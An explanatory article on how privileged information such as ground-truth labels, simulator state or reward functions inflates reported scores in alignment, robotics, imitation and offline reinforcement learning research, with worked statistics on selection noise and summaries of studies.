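# Privileged Training Information in Alignment Research

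## What privileged information is and how it raises a reported score

Alignment research develops methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some of these methods are meant for situations where nobody can check the system's work, but researchers develop them where somebody can check it, because otherwise they could not tell whether the methods work. Privileged information is any information that a method or its developers use during development but that will not be available when someone applies the method to its real target. When that information helps, the method scores higher in the experiment than it can in real use.

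An OpenAI experiment on supervising very capable models is one example. Developers steer today's assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from those comparisons to predict which output a judge would prefer, and the assistant is then trained to score well on the reward model. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when they can't, for instance because a future system has written a million lines of complicated code.

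They had no such system, so they built an analogy from existing models, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, such as answering a yes-or-no question about a text or finding the best move in a chess puzzle, and then had it label more examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model on those labels, and separately trained the larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling. They measured the result as performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling that the method closes. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the large model trained on the small model's labels scores 70%, the PGR is one half.

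The correct labels in this design are the ground truth, which is the correct label, state or reward for a case, as far as the experimenters can establish it. An oracle is any source that returns the ground truth on request, such as an answer key or a simulator's reward function. The target setting is the real use that the experiment represents, here people supervising a system more capable than they are. That setting has no oracle, so developers would have to rely on a proxy, a measurable substitute for the ground truth, such as a reward model's score or agreement with the supervisor's own labels.

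Researchers make many small decisions between having an idea for a method and reporting its final score. They set the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. They also pick a random seed and a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. It is good practice to hold out a test set of labelled cases that are used neither in training nor in these decisions. Burns and colleagues report that they checked performance against ground truth many times while working on their methods, though they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks throughout.

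### Four routes for the answer

The ground truth can affect a result through the training signal, selection and stopping, task construction, or final scoring.

When privileged information is in the training signal, the model's parameters change in response to the answer. Correct labels do this most directly. Rewards computed from a simulator's hidden state have the same effect, as do corrections written by someone with the answer key, and grades from a stronger model when no stronger model will be available in the target setting.

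In selection, the developer uses privileged information to choose among trained models, without using it to change their parameters. For example, a developer trains the same model with ten learning rates and keeps the run that got the most answers right. Stopping is selection within a single run, where the developer keeps the checkpoint that did best on the true labels, which Burns and colleagues themselves call cheating. This route is easy to overlook because the method as written uses no labels. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) found that it was common in imitation learning, where a program learns a behaviour from demonstrations because no reward function describes the task. Yet researchers in that field mostly tuned hyperparameters on the reward function. Hussenot and colleagues point out that if that function were available,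 one could train on it directly and wouldn't need imitation.

Privileged information can enter a study before any training, when researchers construct the task. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into two-way classification problems and roughly balanced the classes, which requires labels. A method can then rely on the answers splitting about evenly, which it could not safely assume for ungraded real problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a more recent study of the same design, Wen, Qiu and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level of a coding task, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. This removed a shortcut and presumably made the task harder. Using labels to construct the task therefore does not always raise scores, but it does make the test problem tidier than the real one in a way that requires knowing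 the answers.

A score estimates how well a procedure, including all the training, tuning and selection, would do if someone repeated it on new cases. Using the answer key only for final scoring, after every other decision is fixed, does no harm because it doesn't change the result being measured. If the answers are used earlier, they become part of the procedure, and the score then describes a procedure that people in the target setting may be unable to repeat.

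Scoring is harmless only if nobody acts on the score. A developer who changes something after a disappointing score and then scores again is using the score to select. Wen and colleagues removed all labels from their AI agents' working environment but let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They concluded that their test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data that developers use to make choices. Chen, Wen and Kirchner separate validation from test data more strictly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For some of their checks, they chose among leading methods by performance on a held-out benchmark, so they call it a validation set in those cases. The test was then an automated audit of the model's behaviour, which they did not use for selection.

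### When missing information matters

The phrase "privileged information" comes from machine learning theory. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, described "learning using privileged information", in which a teacher supplies explanations, comments or comparisons along with the training examples. The learner has these only during training. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on that work, gives a medical example in which the task is to use a patient's current symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year. For past patients, the records also show how symptoms developed over the first three months. The learning algorithm may use this information during training, but it doesn't exist yet for a new patient.

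That arrangement is fine. The three-month records are missing when the finished predictor is in use, but the hospital that trains it has them, as would any other hospital that did the same. In the situation the OpenAI experiment is meant to represent, by contrast, the people doing the training will not have the correct labels. An experiment is a fair test if whoever trains the system for its real purpose will have the same information during training, even if the finished system has to work without it. Otherwise, some of the score may depend on information that those trainers will not have.

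The question includes "at that moment" because information can arrive too late. A company may eventually learn whether a long-range forecast was right, but not in time to choose the checkpoint that made it. The question must also be asked about each ingredient separately, since one experiment can pass on some and fail on others. In the OpenAI design, training the small supervisor on correct labels mostly passes, because the supervisor stands in for people who will bring their own, imperfect competence to the real task. The repeated checks against ground truth during method development fail, because nobody will be able to make them on work that nobody can grade. Hussenot and colleagues apply much the same rule to tuning, arguing that developers should choose hyperparameters strictly under the conditions in which the algorithm will be used.

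### Selection noise

Selection alone can raise a reported score. Suppose a team has twenty variants of a method, differing in hyperparameters and seeds, and each has a true accuracy of exactly 70%. The team scores each variant on its own random draw of 500 labelled items and reports the highest score.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The score then has a standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points, so a variant with a true accuracy of 70% will often score 68% or 72%.

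The best of twenty such scores is likely to be one of the lucky ones. For n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the largest is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. This is a special case of the general formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, sets out. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, replace the integral with (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 1.87 for n = 20. The winner can therefore expect to land 1.87 standard errors above its true accuracy, or 3.8 points, and the team reports about 73.8% for a method that is 70% accurate. Those 3.8 points are selection noise, the part of a winner's score that is luck and disappears on fresh test data.

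Selection noise grows slowly with the number of variants. For 150 variants, the multiplier is 2.65, which would mean 5.4 points on a 500-item test like this one. Chen and colleagues describe a best result selected from roughly that many scored methods as biased upwards. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

In practice a team scores all twenty variants on the same 500 items, which reduces the expected excess in the winning score. If the items happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this doesn't affect which variant wins. Only luck that favours one variant over another can do that. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average,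 two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They also found high similarity within large hyperparameter searches, which are closer to the case of twenty variants of one method.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) draws a rule of thumb from a very large number of language model pairs. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the variance of one model's score. It would be twice as large if the scores were independent, so the rule implies a correlation of about one half. This correlation reduces the 3.8 points to 2.7, which makes the winner's reported score about 72.7%. Much of the remaining 2.7 points comes from randomness in how a language model generates answers. Giving the models the same questions doesn't cancel this randomness, but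 averaging several answers per question reduces it.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on real leaderboards, using a method that allows for any correlation between models on the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks and 173 competing entries, the two tied leaders score 79.2%, and about 0.9 points of that is inflation. This is well below the figure for twenty equal variants, as expected when the entries share their tasks and most have little chance of ranking first. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues also checked the effect directly by splitting each benchmark at random, picking the winner on one half and rescoring it on the other. The winner's score fell by 2.4 points on average. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier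 than scores on the whole, so this drop overstates the inflation on the full leaderboards.

These calculations assume that the variants were fixed in advance. Researchers usually look at one score before deciding what to try next, which in theory can produce a much larger error. Mania and colleagues explain that the error for k variants fixed beforehand is on the order of √(log k / n), whereas an adaptive strategy can push the bias as high as √(k / n). They also note that the bias on real benchmarks has been far smaller than this worst case. When other researchers built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks that the field had reused for years, they found little or no overfitting from the reuse. On a test of reasonable size, selection noise usually comes to only a few points, and the remedy is well known.

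### Selection advantage

Equally accurate variants are an artificial case, so suppose instead that the true accuracies of the twenty are evenly spaced from 62% to 78%. A developer with labels can now find a variant that really is better. With unlimited labelled data, the developer would always choose the 78% variant. With 500 items and independent errors, a slightly less accurate variant sometimes scores highest by chance, and the chosen variant's true accuracy is on average a little over 77%. A developer with no labels or other information about the variants picks at random and gets 70% on average.

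| True accuracy of the 20 variants | Winner's score on the 500 items | Winner's score on fresh items | Variant picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70% | 73.8% | 70% | 70% |
| Evenly spaced, 62% to 78% | about 79% | about 77% | 70% |

In the second row, the labels added about nine points to the reported score. Two of those points were selection noise and disappear when the variant is tested on new items. The other seven remain on any number of new items from the same source, because the chosen variant really is better. This real gain is called the selection advantage, and it depends on the labels because the developer could recognise the better variant only by seeing the ground truth.

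This is not a concern in most of machine learning. A company that tunes a spam filter on labelled mail will have labelled mail the next time it tunes one, so it can repeat the gain and may fairly count it. A method for supervising work that nobody can grade is different. Its future users will have the twenty variants but no way to tell which one scores 78%. They should expect a score nearer 70%, even though a properly run held-out test of the selected variant would give 77%.

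Selection noise is largest when the variants are equally good, because luck alone then decides which one scores highest. The selection advantage is zero in that case and grows as the variants differ more in quality. A method that is very sensitive to its settings can therefore show little selection noise and a large selection advantage. Statistical corrections of the kind Xu and colleagues propose address only the noise.

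Seven points is an upper estimate for this example because random choice is a weak baseline. A developer without labels may still have a proxy that roughly tracks accuracy. If choosing by the proxy yields a variant that is 75% accurate, the labels added only about two points. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the best label-free selection method available in the target setting, and further testing of the variant chosen with labels can't measure it. A team has to make the selection twice, once with the labels and once without, and score both chosen variants on fresh items.

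## Robots trained with the simulator's hidden state

Robotics is the clearest case of legitimate privileged information. A robot arm that learns by trial and error needs many attempts, which are slow on real hardware and can damage the arm or its surroundings. Roboticists therefore often train in a simulator and then run the result on the real machine. The simulator holds the exact position and speed of every object in the scene, whereas the real robot has only its camera and other sensors. Anyone who trains another robot this way will also have these exact values, so an experiment that uses them in training is still a fair test.

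### The actor and the critic

A task is partially observable when the agent, here the robot's control program, cannot access the full state of its environment. It receives observations, such as camera images, which may leave out something important, so it may have to rely on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action given that history. Each action brings a reward, which may be zero. The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt, with later ones discounted slightly, and the aim of training is a high expected return.

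Policy gradient methods run the current policy and shift its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return J. That direction is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ],

where π is the policy, hₜ and aₜ are the history and action at step t, γ is the discount factor, and Q(h, a) is the expected return from taking action a after history h. Nobody knows Q exactly, so actor-critic algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic learns to estimate returns, often as a value V(h), the expected return after history h before the agent has chosen its next action. The algorithm can then replace Q with

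δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h),

where r is the reward just received and h′ is the history one step later. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes that action more likely.

The robot needs only the actor once training is over, so the critic can use information that the robot will never have. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, applied this idea to a robot arm. Their method works as follows:

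1. The simulator sets up a scene and a goal, such as a block on a table and a target position for it, and renders both as images.
2. The actor receives the images and chooses a movement. The algorithm adds random noise so that the arm tries different things.
3. The algorithm stores the full state, the image, the movement and the reward, along with the state and image that follow.
4. It trains the critic on the stored states, without the images.
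5. It trains the actor, which receives only images, to choose movements that the critic rates highly.
6. The engineers discard the critic and run the actor on the real robot's camera images.

The reward also depended on hidden information. The simulator gave a reward only when the block was within a small distance of its target, and checking this requires the block's exact position. Pinto and colleagues also randomly varied the textures, lighting and camera position during training so that the actor would not depend on how the simulator looked.

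They then gave the real arm five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. It succeeded in all 15. When the critic had to learn from images instead of the state, the arm failed all 15, probably because a critic learns much faster from the state, a short list of positions and speeds, than from images of 40,000 numbers each. Fifteen attempts are few, but the difference is too large to be explained by luck.

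### Why the critic also needs the history

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) points out that the camera in these experiments had an almost unobstructed view, so the images contained nearly everything in the state. The paper shows that a critic given only the state can mislead the actor in tasks where the agent has to gather information first.

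A small game illustrates the problem. A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong one gives −1, and either ends the game. The agent may first look to see where the prize is, for a reward of −0.1. An agent that looks and then opens the right door gets 0.9 in total, while one that guesses averages 0.

The state of this game is the location of the prize. Looking gives the agent information but doesn't move the prize, so a critic that receives only the state assigns the same value V before and after the look. Ignoring the discount, δ for looking is −0.1 + V − V = −0.1. For a guess, δ averages 0 − V. Suppose the agent has learned to open the right door after looking, but looks in only 5% of games. V then converges to the average return per game, 0.045, so the average δ is −0.1 for looking and −0.045 for guessing. Training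 therefore makes looking even rarer, although its average return is 0.9 higher than that of guessing.

If the critic also receives the history, it can assign a value of 1 to an agent that has looked. Looking then scores −0.1 + 1 − 0.045 = 0.855 and guessing still scores −0.045, so the difference is 0.9, which is correct.

Baisero and Amato prove this in general. The policy gradient requires V(h), the value of the history h. A critic that receives both the history and the state s estimates V(h, s). Averaging V(h, s) over the states that are possible given the history gives V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h], so the actor's expected update is correct if the critic is accurate. No such equation holds in general for V(s), because the agent's future behaviour depends on a history that the state does not record. For the same reason, V(s) often isn't well defined, since it can depend on how far into the task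 the agent is when it reaches the state.

The experiments covered eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs each. In two of them, called Heaven-Hell, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork leads to heaven. Only the critic that received both history and state produced a policy that solved these two tasks. The state-only critic failed completely on four of the eight tasks and did about as well as the best method on one. Adding the state to an ordinary critic, which receives only the history, improved learning on five tasks and made no clear difference on the other three.

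### What the hidden state adds

In theory, the hidden state doesn't change which policy is best. A critic without it would lead to the same policy given enough data and a good enough memory, so the benefit should be faster or more reliable learning. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps mainly as a convenient summary of the history. If they are right, a state drawn at random from those consistent with the history would work as well as the true one.

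Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, identify a more specific benefit, for agents with limited memory. Such an agent may end up with the same memory after two histories that call for different actions, a problem known as aliasing. An agent that remembers only its latest image, for example, no longer knows what it saw behind it a moment ago. Lambrechts and colleagues derive upper bounds on the critic's error after a finite amount of training. For an ordinary critic, the bound includes an aliasing term, which for one-step updates is

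(2 / (1 − γ)) ‖ E[ Σₖ γᵏ TV(b̂ₖ, bₖ) ] ‖.

Here bₖ is the probability distribution over hidden states given the full history, b̂ₖ is the distribution given only what the agent remembers, TV is the total variation distance between them, and the outer bars denote an average over starting situations. The term disappears when the critic receives the state as well as the agent's memory, but the error in fitting the actor's update to the critic's estimates may grow. The proof assumes linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the memory. A smaller upper bound also does not guarantee a smaller error.

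The hidden state also does not make every such problem tractable. In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the standard method can need a number of training episodes that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. They avoid this with a variant that first uses the simulator's states to learn how to estimate the hidden state from recent observations.

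The critic also doesn't need the whole state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove that the policy gradient stays unbiased when the critic receives any state-dependent signal along with the history. In one synthetic environment, the agent observed two of the state's five features, but the reward depended almost entirely on two others. Returns summed over the whole of training were about 106,000 with an ordinary critic, 119,000 with a critic that received all five features, and 123,000 with one that received the agent's two features and the two that mattered for the reward. The gap between the last two figures is well within the variation between runs, so the partial signal did about as well as the full state.

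On 12 benchmark tasks, partial signals often matched or beat the full state, but on one memory task the ordinary critic did best. For six of the tasks, Ebi and colleagues show only the best-performing variant of their method, which may explain a little of its lead.

### The imitation gap

Researchers can also use the simulator to train an expert that receives the full state, then train a student that has only the robot's sensors to copy the expert. Learning is much easier with the full state, but the expert's behaviour may make sense only with information the student lacks.

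In the door game, the expert already knows where the prize is, so it opens the correct door at once and never gives up reward to look first. The student sees two identical doors and an expert that opens each one half the time. The closest it can come to copying the expert is to open a door at random, which earns 0 on average. The best policy without privileged information earns 0.9, but it starts by looking, which the expert never does.

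Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They show that a student trained with the usual imitation loss, if it can represent any policy based on its observations, learns

π_student(o) = E[ π_expert(s) | o ],

the average of the expert's action probabilities over all the states that could have produced the observation o. More data makes the student a more accurate copy of this average, which may be a bad policy.

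Averaging can cause mistakes besides failing to look first, because it ignores how much is at stake in each state. Cai and colleagues construct a problem with one decision, two states and two actions in which the student remains suboptimal even with unlimited data. Suppose two states are equally likely and the agent can't tell them apart. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while action B gives 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The expert takes A in the first state and B in the second, so the student takes each half the time and averages 0.275, whereas always taking A would average 0.5.

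Copying the expert does work if the student can infer what the expert knows. Cai and colleagues prove that copying is efficient when the first observation determines the first state, and each later state is determined by the previous state, the last action and the new observation. A robot whose sensors reveal everything relevant, perhaps after a few steps, can meet this condition.

Weihs and colleagues measured how bad the gap can be in a game with several doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which never changes. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and goes straight to it. With four doors, its imitator averages −0.67, whereas an agent that learned the code would get 1. In their experiment, imitation scored −0.59, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0, and combinations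 of the two that didn't adapt to the situation scored −0.17.

Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It trains an extra copy of the student by imitation alone and checks how closely that copy matches the expert in each situation. It weights the imitation loss by exp(−αd), where d is the distance between the copy's policy and the expert's and α is a constant, and gives the remaining weight to learning from reward. At the start of the two-door game, the expert is certain and the copy is split evenly, so the student would learn mostly from reward.

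The gap also appears outside games designed to show it. Weihs and colleagues trained agents to find a named type of object in simulated homes, with an expert that could compute the shortest path to it. Imitating the expert succeeded in 13.6% of searches, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning without an expert and 29.9% for ADVISOR. When the agents instead received the coordinates of their destination, imitation reached 76.7%, reinforcement learning 79.0% and ADVISOR 88.2%. Presumably, agents can reproduce much more of the expert's route when they know where they are going.

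Pinto and colleagues also tried imitation on their robot arm. They first trained an expert on full states, and it performed its tasks perfectly. The best imitator succeeded in 3 of 15 real attempts, all of them at picking up the block. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the expert may have relied on something absent from the images, although this is hard to reconcile with Baisero and Amato's point that the images showed almost everything.

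Under the result of Ebi and colleagues, training can use an expert without making the actor copy it. The expert's chosen action depends on the state, so the critic can validly use it to estimate returns more accurately. The actor still learns from reward and remains free to look before it opens a door.

### Language models that have seen the answer

In 2026, several groups applied teacher-student training to language models, using a single model in both roles. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation. The student copy receives a mathematics problem and writes an attempt. The teacher copy, which keeps the model's original parameters, receives the same problem together with a worked solution. It writes nothing itself, but at every token of the student's attempt (a word or part of a word) it assigns probabilities to what should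 come next. Training moves the student towards these probabilities by minimising

Σₙ KL( p_teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) ‖ p_student(· | x, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) ),

where x is the problem, y* the solution, ŷ₍<ₙ₎ the student's attempt up to token n, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Afterwards, the model has to solve new problems without a solution in front of it.

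Zhao and colleagues tested this on three sets of competition problems. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 training steps, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers reached only 37.7%, even at its best checkpoint. Larger models improved less. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 61.8% to 63.4%, and the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 61.2% to 61.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 63.6% at its best checkpoints, but most of that larger gain depends on using the test scores to decide when to stop training.

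These figures don't show how much the worked solution contributed, because a model may also improve for other reasons during this training. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, repeated the training with and without it. They prepared 5,319 problems, each with six versions of the privileged information that ranged from the bare answer to a complete chain of reasoning. They also trained students whose teacher saw no answer at all, or the answer to a different problem. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains on 384 test problems after 100 steps were:

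| What the teacher saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 1.80 |
| The answer to another problem | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| The complete chain of reasoning | 2.38 |

More than half of even the largest gain appeared without privileged information. The polished solution added 1.3 points, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six versions. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added a clearer 2.0 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 every version they tracked had fallen below the untrained model.

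A teacher with no extra information can still help because it runs in a mode meant for long reasoning, while the student, a copy of the same model, answers directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training carries some of the model's existing reasoning ability from the first mode to the second. When they let the student reason at length during training too, with the same solutions, its performance fell instead of improving.

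Other controls suggest that the correct answer matters less than one might expect. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher either correct or incorrect solutions written by a larger model. On text problems, the student gained 1.95 points either way. On problems with images, it gained 3.69 points with correct solutions and 2.98 with incorrect ones. With correct solutions written by the small model, the gains were only 0.83 and 1.02 points, so most of the benefit came from the larger model's reasoning. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a worked solution to an unrelated problem helped more than the correct answer alone, on average across five model settings.

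Radevski and colleagues' experiment still relied on ground truth, however. They used an answer key to find problems that the larger model had solved at least once and failed at least once, so the wrong solutions were probably near misses. Most of the student's attempts also reached the length limit before stating an answer, so the final answer had little chance to matter. The method remains untested on problems that the larger model can never solve.

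Self-distillation could also have an imitation gap, since a teacher that already has the solution has little need to check its work. Zhang and colleagues found that, whichever of the six versions it saw, the teacher gave words such as "wait" and "check" a lower probability on average than the student did. This resembles the expert that never looks behind the doors. But when they weakened the training signal on those words, the student used them about as often as before, so the experiment doesn't establish that this gap causes the losses.

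### The next training run

A team that finishes one robot arm and starts on another can reuse the simulator, including its hidden states and rewards. Developers who train a model on competition mathematics can likewise reuse the solutions to train its successor. Someone overseeing work that nobody can check has no such resource, because there is no record of the correct answers to train a critic on, and no expert has seen them.

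The overseer could train on simpler tasks with known answers and hope that the result carries over, much as roboticists do with simulators. But roboticists can check whether it did by watching the real robot. When Pinto and colleagues trained actors without the random variation in textures, lighting and camera position, the actors performed perfectly in the simulator and then failed all 15 attempts on the real arm. If an oversight method failed in the same way on work that nobody could check, its users might never find out.

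## Imitation and offline learning tuned on a reward they are meant to lack

Unlike the roboticists who train with hidden states, the intended users of imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning lack something that simulators provide. Imitation learning is for tasks where nobody can write down the reward function, such as driving considerately. Offline reinforcement learning is for tasks where trying out a half-trained policy would be dangerous or expensive, such as choosing medical treatments. The program instead learns from a fixed record of past actions and the rewards that followed, and it doesn't act until someone deploys it.

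Researchers develop imitation and offline learning methods on simulated benchmarks, where they have the reward function and can run a policy as often as they like. They generally respect each method's restrictions during training but not during tuning. To tune, they train many policies with different hyperparameters, run each one in the simulator, and report the settings that earned the most reward. People who use these methods in practice can't choose settings this way.

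### Tuning imitation without a reward

Hussenot and colleagues measured how much this matters for three imitation algorithms. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and rewards the policy when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) rewards the policy for staying close to the expert's states and actions, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

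Hussenot and colleagues used nine simulated tasks. In five, a body such as a two-legged walker or a humanoid has to move forward. In the other four, known as Adroit, a robotic hand turns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers in a nail. For each algorithm on each task, the researchers drew 100 hyperparameter configurations and trained each with five random seeds, for a total of 13,500 policies.

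They then simulated practitioners who had to choose among these policies. Each practitioner drew 25 of the 100 configurations at random, compared the trained policies on a single measure and kept the best. The experimenters repeated this 100 times for each measure and scored every choice by its true return, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the average demonstration. Besides the true return itself, the practitioners used four proxies:

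- Action error is the mean squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's, in states taken from the demonstrations.
- State divergence is the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visits when it runs and the states in the demonstrations.
- Unfamiliarity is the error of a network trained on the expert's data, which tends to rise when the policy reaches states unlike the expert's.
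- Learned reward is the policy's total reward according to the function that the imitation algorithm constructed for itself.

State divergence worked best. Practitioners who used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings got roughly the expert's return on both the walking and hand tasks. Action error did worse, though it reached at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of algorithm and task. It ignores how a mistake changes the states that follow. Selecting by action error also tended to favour behavioural cloning even when another algorithm was better, probably because behavioural cloning minimises action error. The learned reward was usually worse still. In adversarial imitation the reward function keeps changing during training, so totals from two runs aren't on the same scale.

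The results for single algorithms on the Adroit tasks were less encouraging. All three algorithms did far better when their settings were chosen by true return than by a proxy, so the usual way of reporting results would have greatly overstated what a user without a reward function could achieve. Part of this gap arises because the true return is better for identifying good settings. Part is probably luck, since the same return seems to have been used both to select the best candidate and to report its performance. Each policy was evaluated 20 times during training, so a practitioner who could also choose when to stop had up to 500 candidates, which left plenty of room for luck.

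### Imitators that beat the expert

Some imitators chosen by true return did better than the expert they copied. On a scale where a perfect copy would score 1, behavioural cloning and PWIL both scored 1.24 on the hammer task, and adversarial imitation scored 1.28. PWIL scored 1.32 on the humanoid. Nothing in these algorithms favours departures from the expert that earn more reward. But 25 imperfect copies each depart from the expert differently, and choosing by reward keeps the one whose departures helped most. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that the high scores are an artefact of selection.

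A score above 1 doesn't by itself prove that a method was tuned on the reward, because an imitator can fairly beat an inconsistent expert by averaging out the expert's random mistakes. Tuning on the reward can also go unnoticed when the score is below 1. If a method would score 0.5 with settings its users could find, and tuning raises that to 0.9, the result looks normal.

### Borrowing settings from other tasks

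A practitioner with no reward function for one task may have one for a similar task, and could tune the algorithm's settings on that task instead. This uses no privileged information, provided that real users would also have the other task. Hussenot and colleagues found that this works well for some algorithms and tasks and very badly for others. Behavioural cloning matched the expert at opening the door no matter which of the nine tasks was used to choose its settings. Adversarial imitation scored 1.10 on the humanoid when its settings were chosen on the humanoid, but only 0.06 to 0.31 when they were chosen on any other task.

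Tuning on several tasks gave better results than tuning on one, but choosing settings by state divergence on the task itself worked better than using settings tuned on all the other tasks in the same group. Reusing settings from other tasks is still attractive when tuning is resource-intensive, because it requires no new search.

Researchers continued to tune imitation learning by reward after these results. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) scored each configuration in its search by the highest average reward from ten evaluations spread over training. Each average came from only ten attempts, so it was noisy, and the search took the maximum first over checkpoints and then over configurations. A benchmark can prevent this tuning by having no reward function, as in BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks that people judge.

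### How many policies may one try?

Measuring state divergence requires running the policy, so it can't help where running policies must be avoided. But this restriction is seldom absolute in practice. A factory might have time to try three controllers for an afternoon each, and a hospital might be able to try one treatment policy at most. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) therefore proposed reporting results for a range of online evaluation budgets, where the budget B is the number of policies the user can try in the real environment.

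Suppose a researcher has trained N policies and knows the true return V of each. The quantity to report is the expected return of the best of B policies chosen at random. With the policies sorted from worst to best, and B independent draws, this is

Σᵢ Vᵢ [ (i/N)ᴮ − ((i − 1)/N)ᴮ ],

where the bracket is the probability that policy i is the best one drawn. A single hyperparameter search thus yields a whole curve, from B = 1, where the user deploys one policy blind, up to the large budgets that most papers assume without saying so.

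Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the idea to published results for several algorithms on a simulated hopping robot. Behavioural cloning ignores the recorded rewards and copies the actions in the data. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, gives deliberately low value estimates to actions that the data don't cover. PLAS, BREMEN and CRR are other offline algorithms.

| Algorithm | Configurations | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 8 | Best of all |
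|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 |

Behavioural cloning is ahead for anyone who can try at most four policies, although CQL wins easily in the last column, which is the one a paper would normally report. CRR and BREMEN swap ranks somewhere between four and eight policies. The last column is also unfair because it compares the best of 30 attempts at CQL with the best of three at behavioural cloning.

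To rule out that explanation, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran their own comparison with equal numbers of configurations, on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Behavioural cloning was again competitive on small budgets, probably because its results vary less with its settings, so a random configuration is less likely to be bad.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also tried choosing the policies by a proxy computed from the recorded data instead of at random. No proxy was best everywhere, and with small budgets random choice was sometimes as good as any proxy. They acknowledge that the curves show only the best policy found and ignore any harm done while trying the others. In medicine or driving, that harm may be the main concern.

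### Charging for every episode

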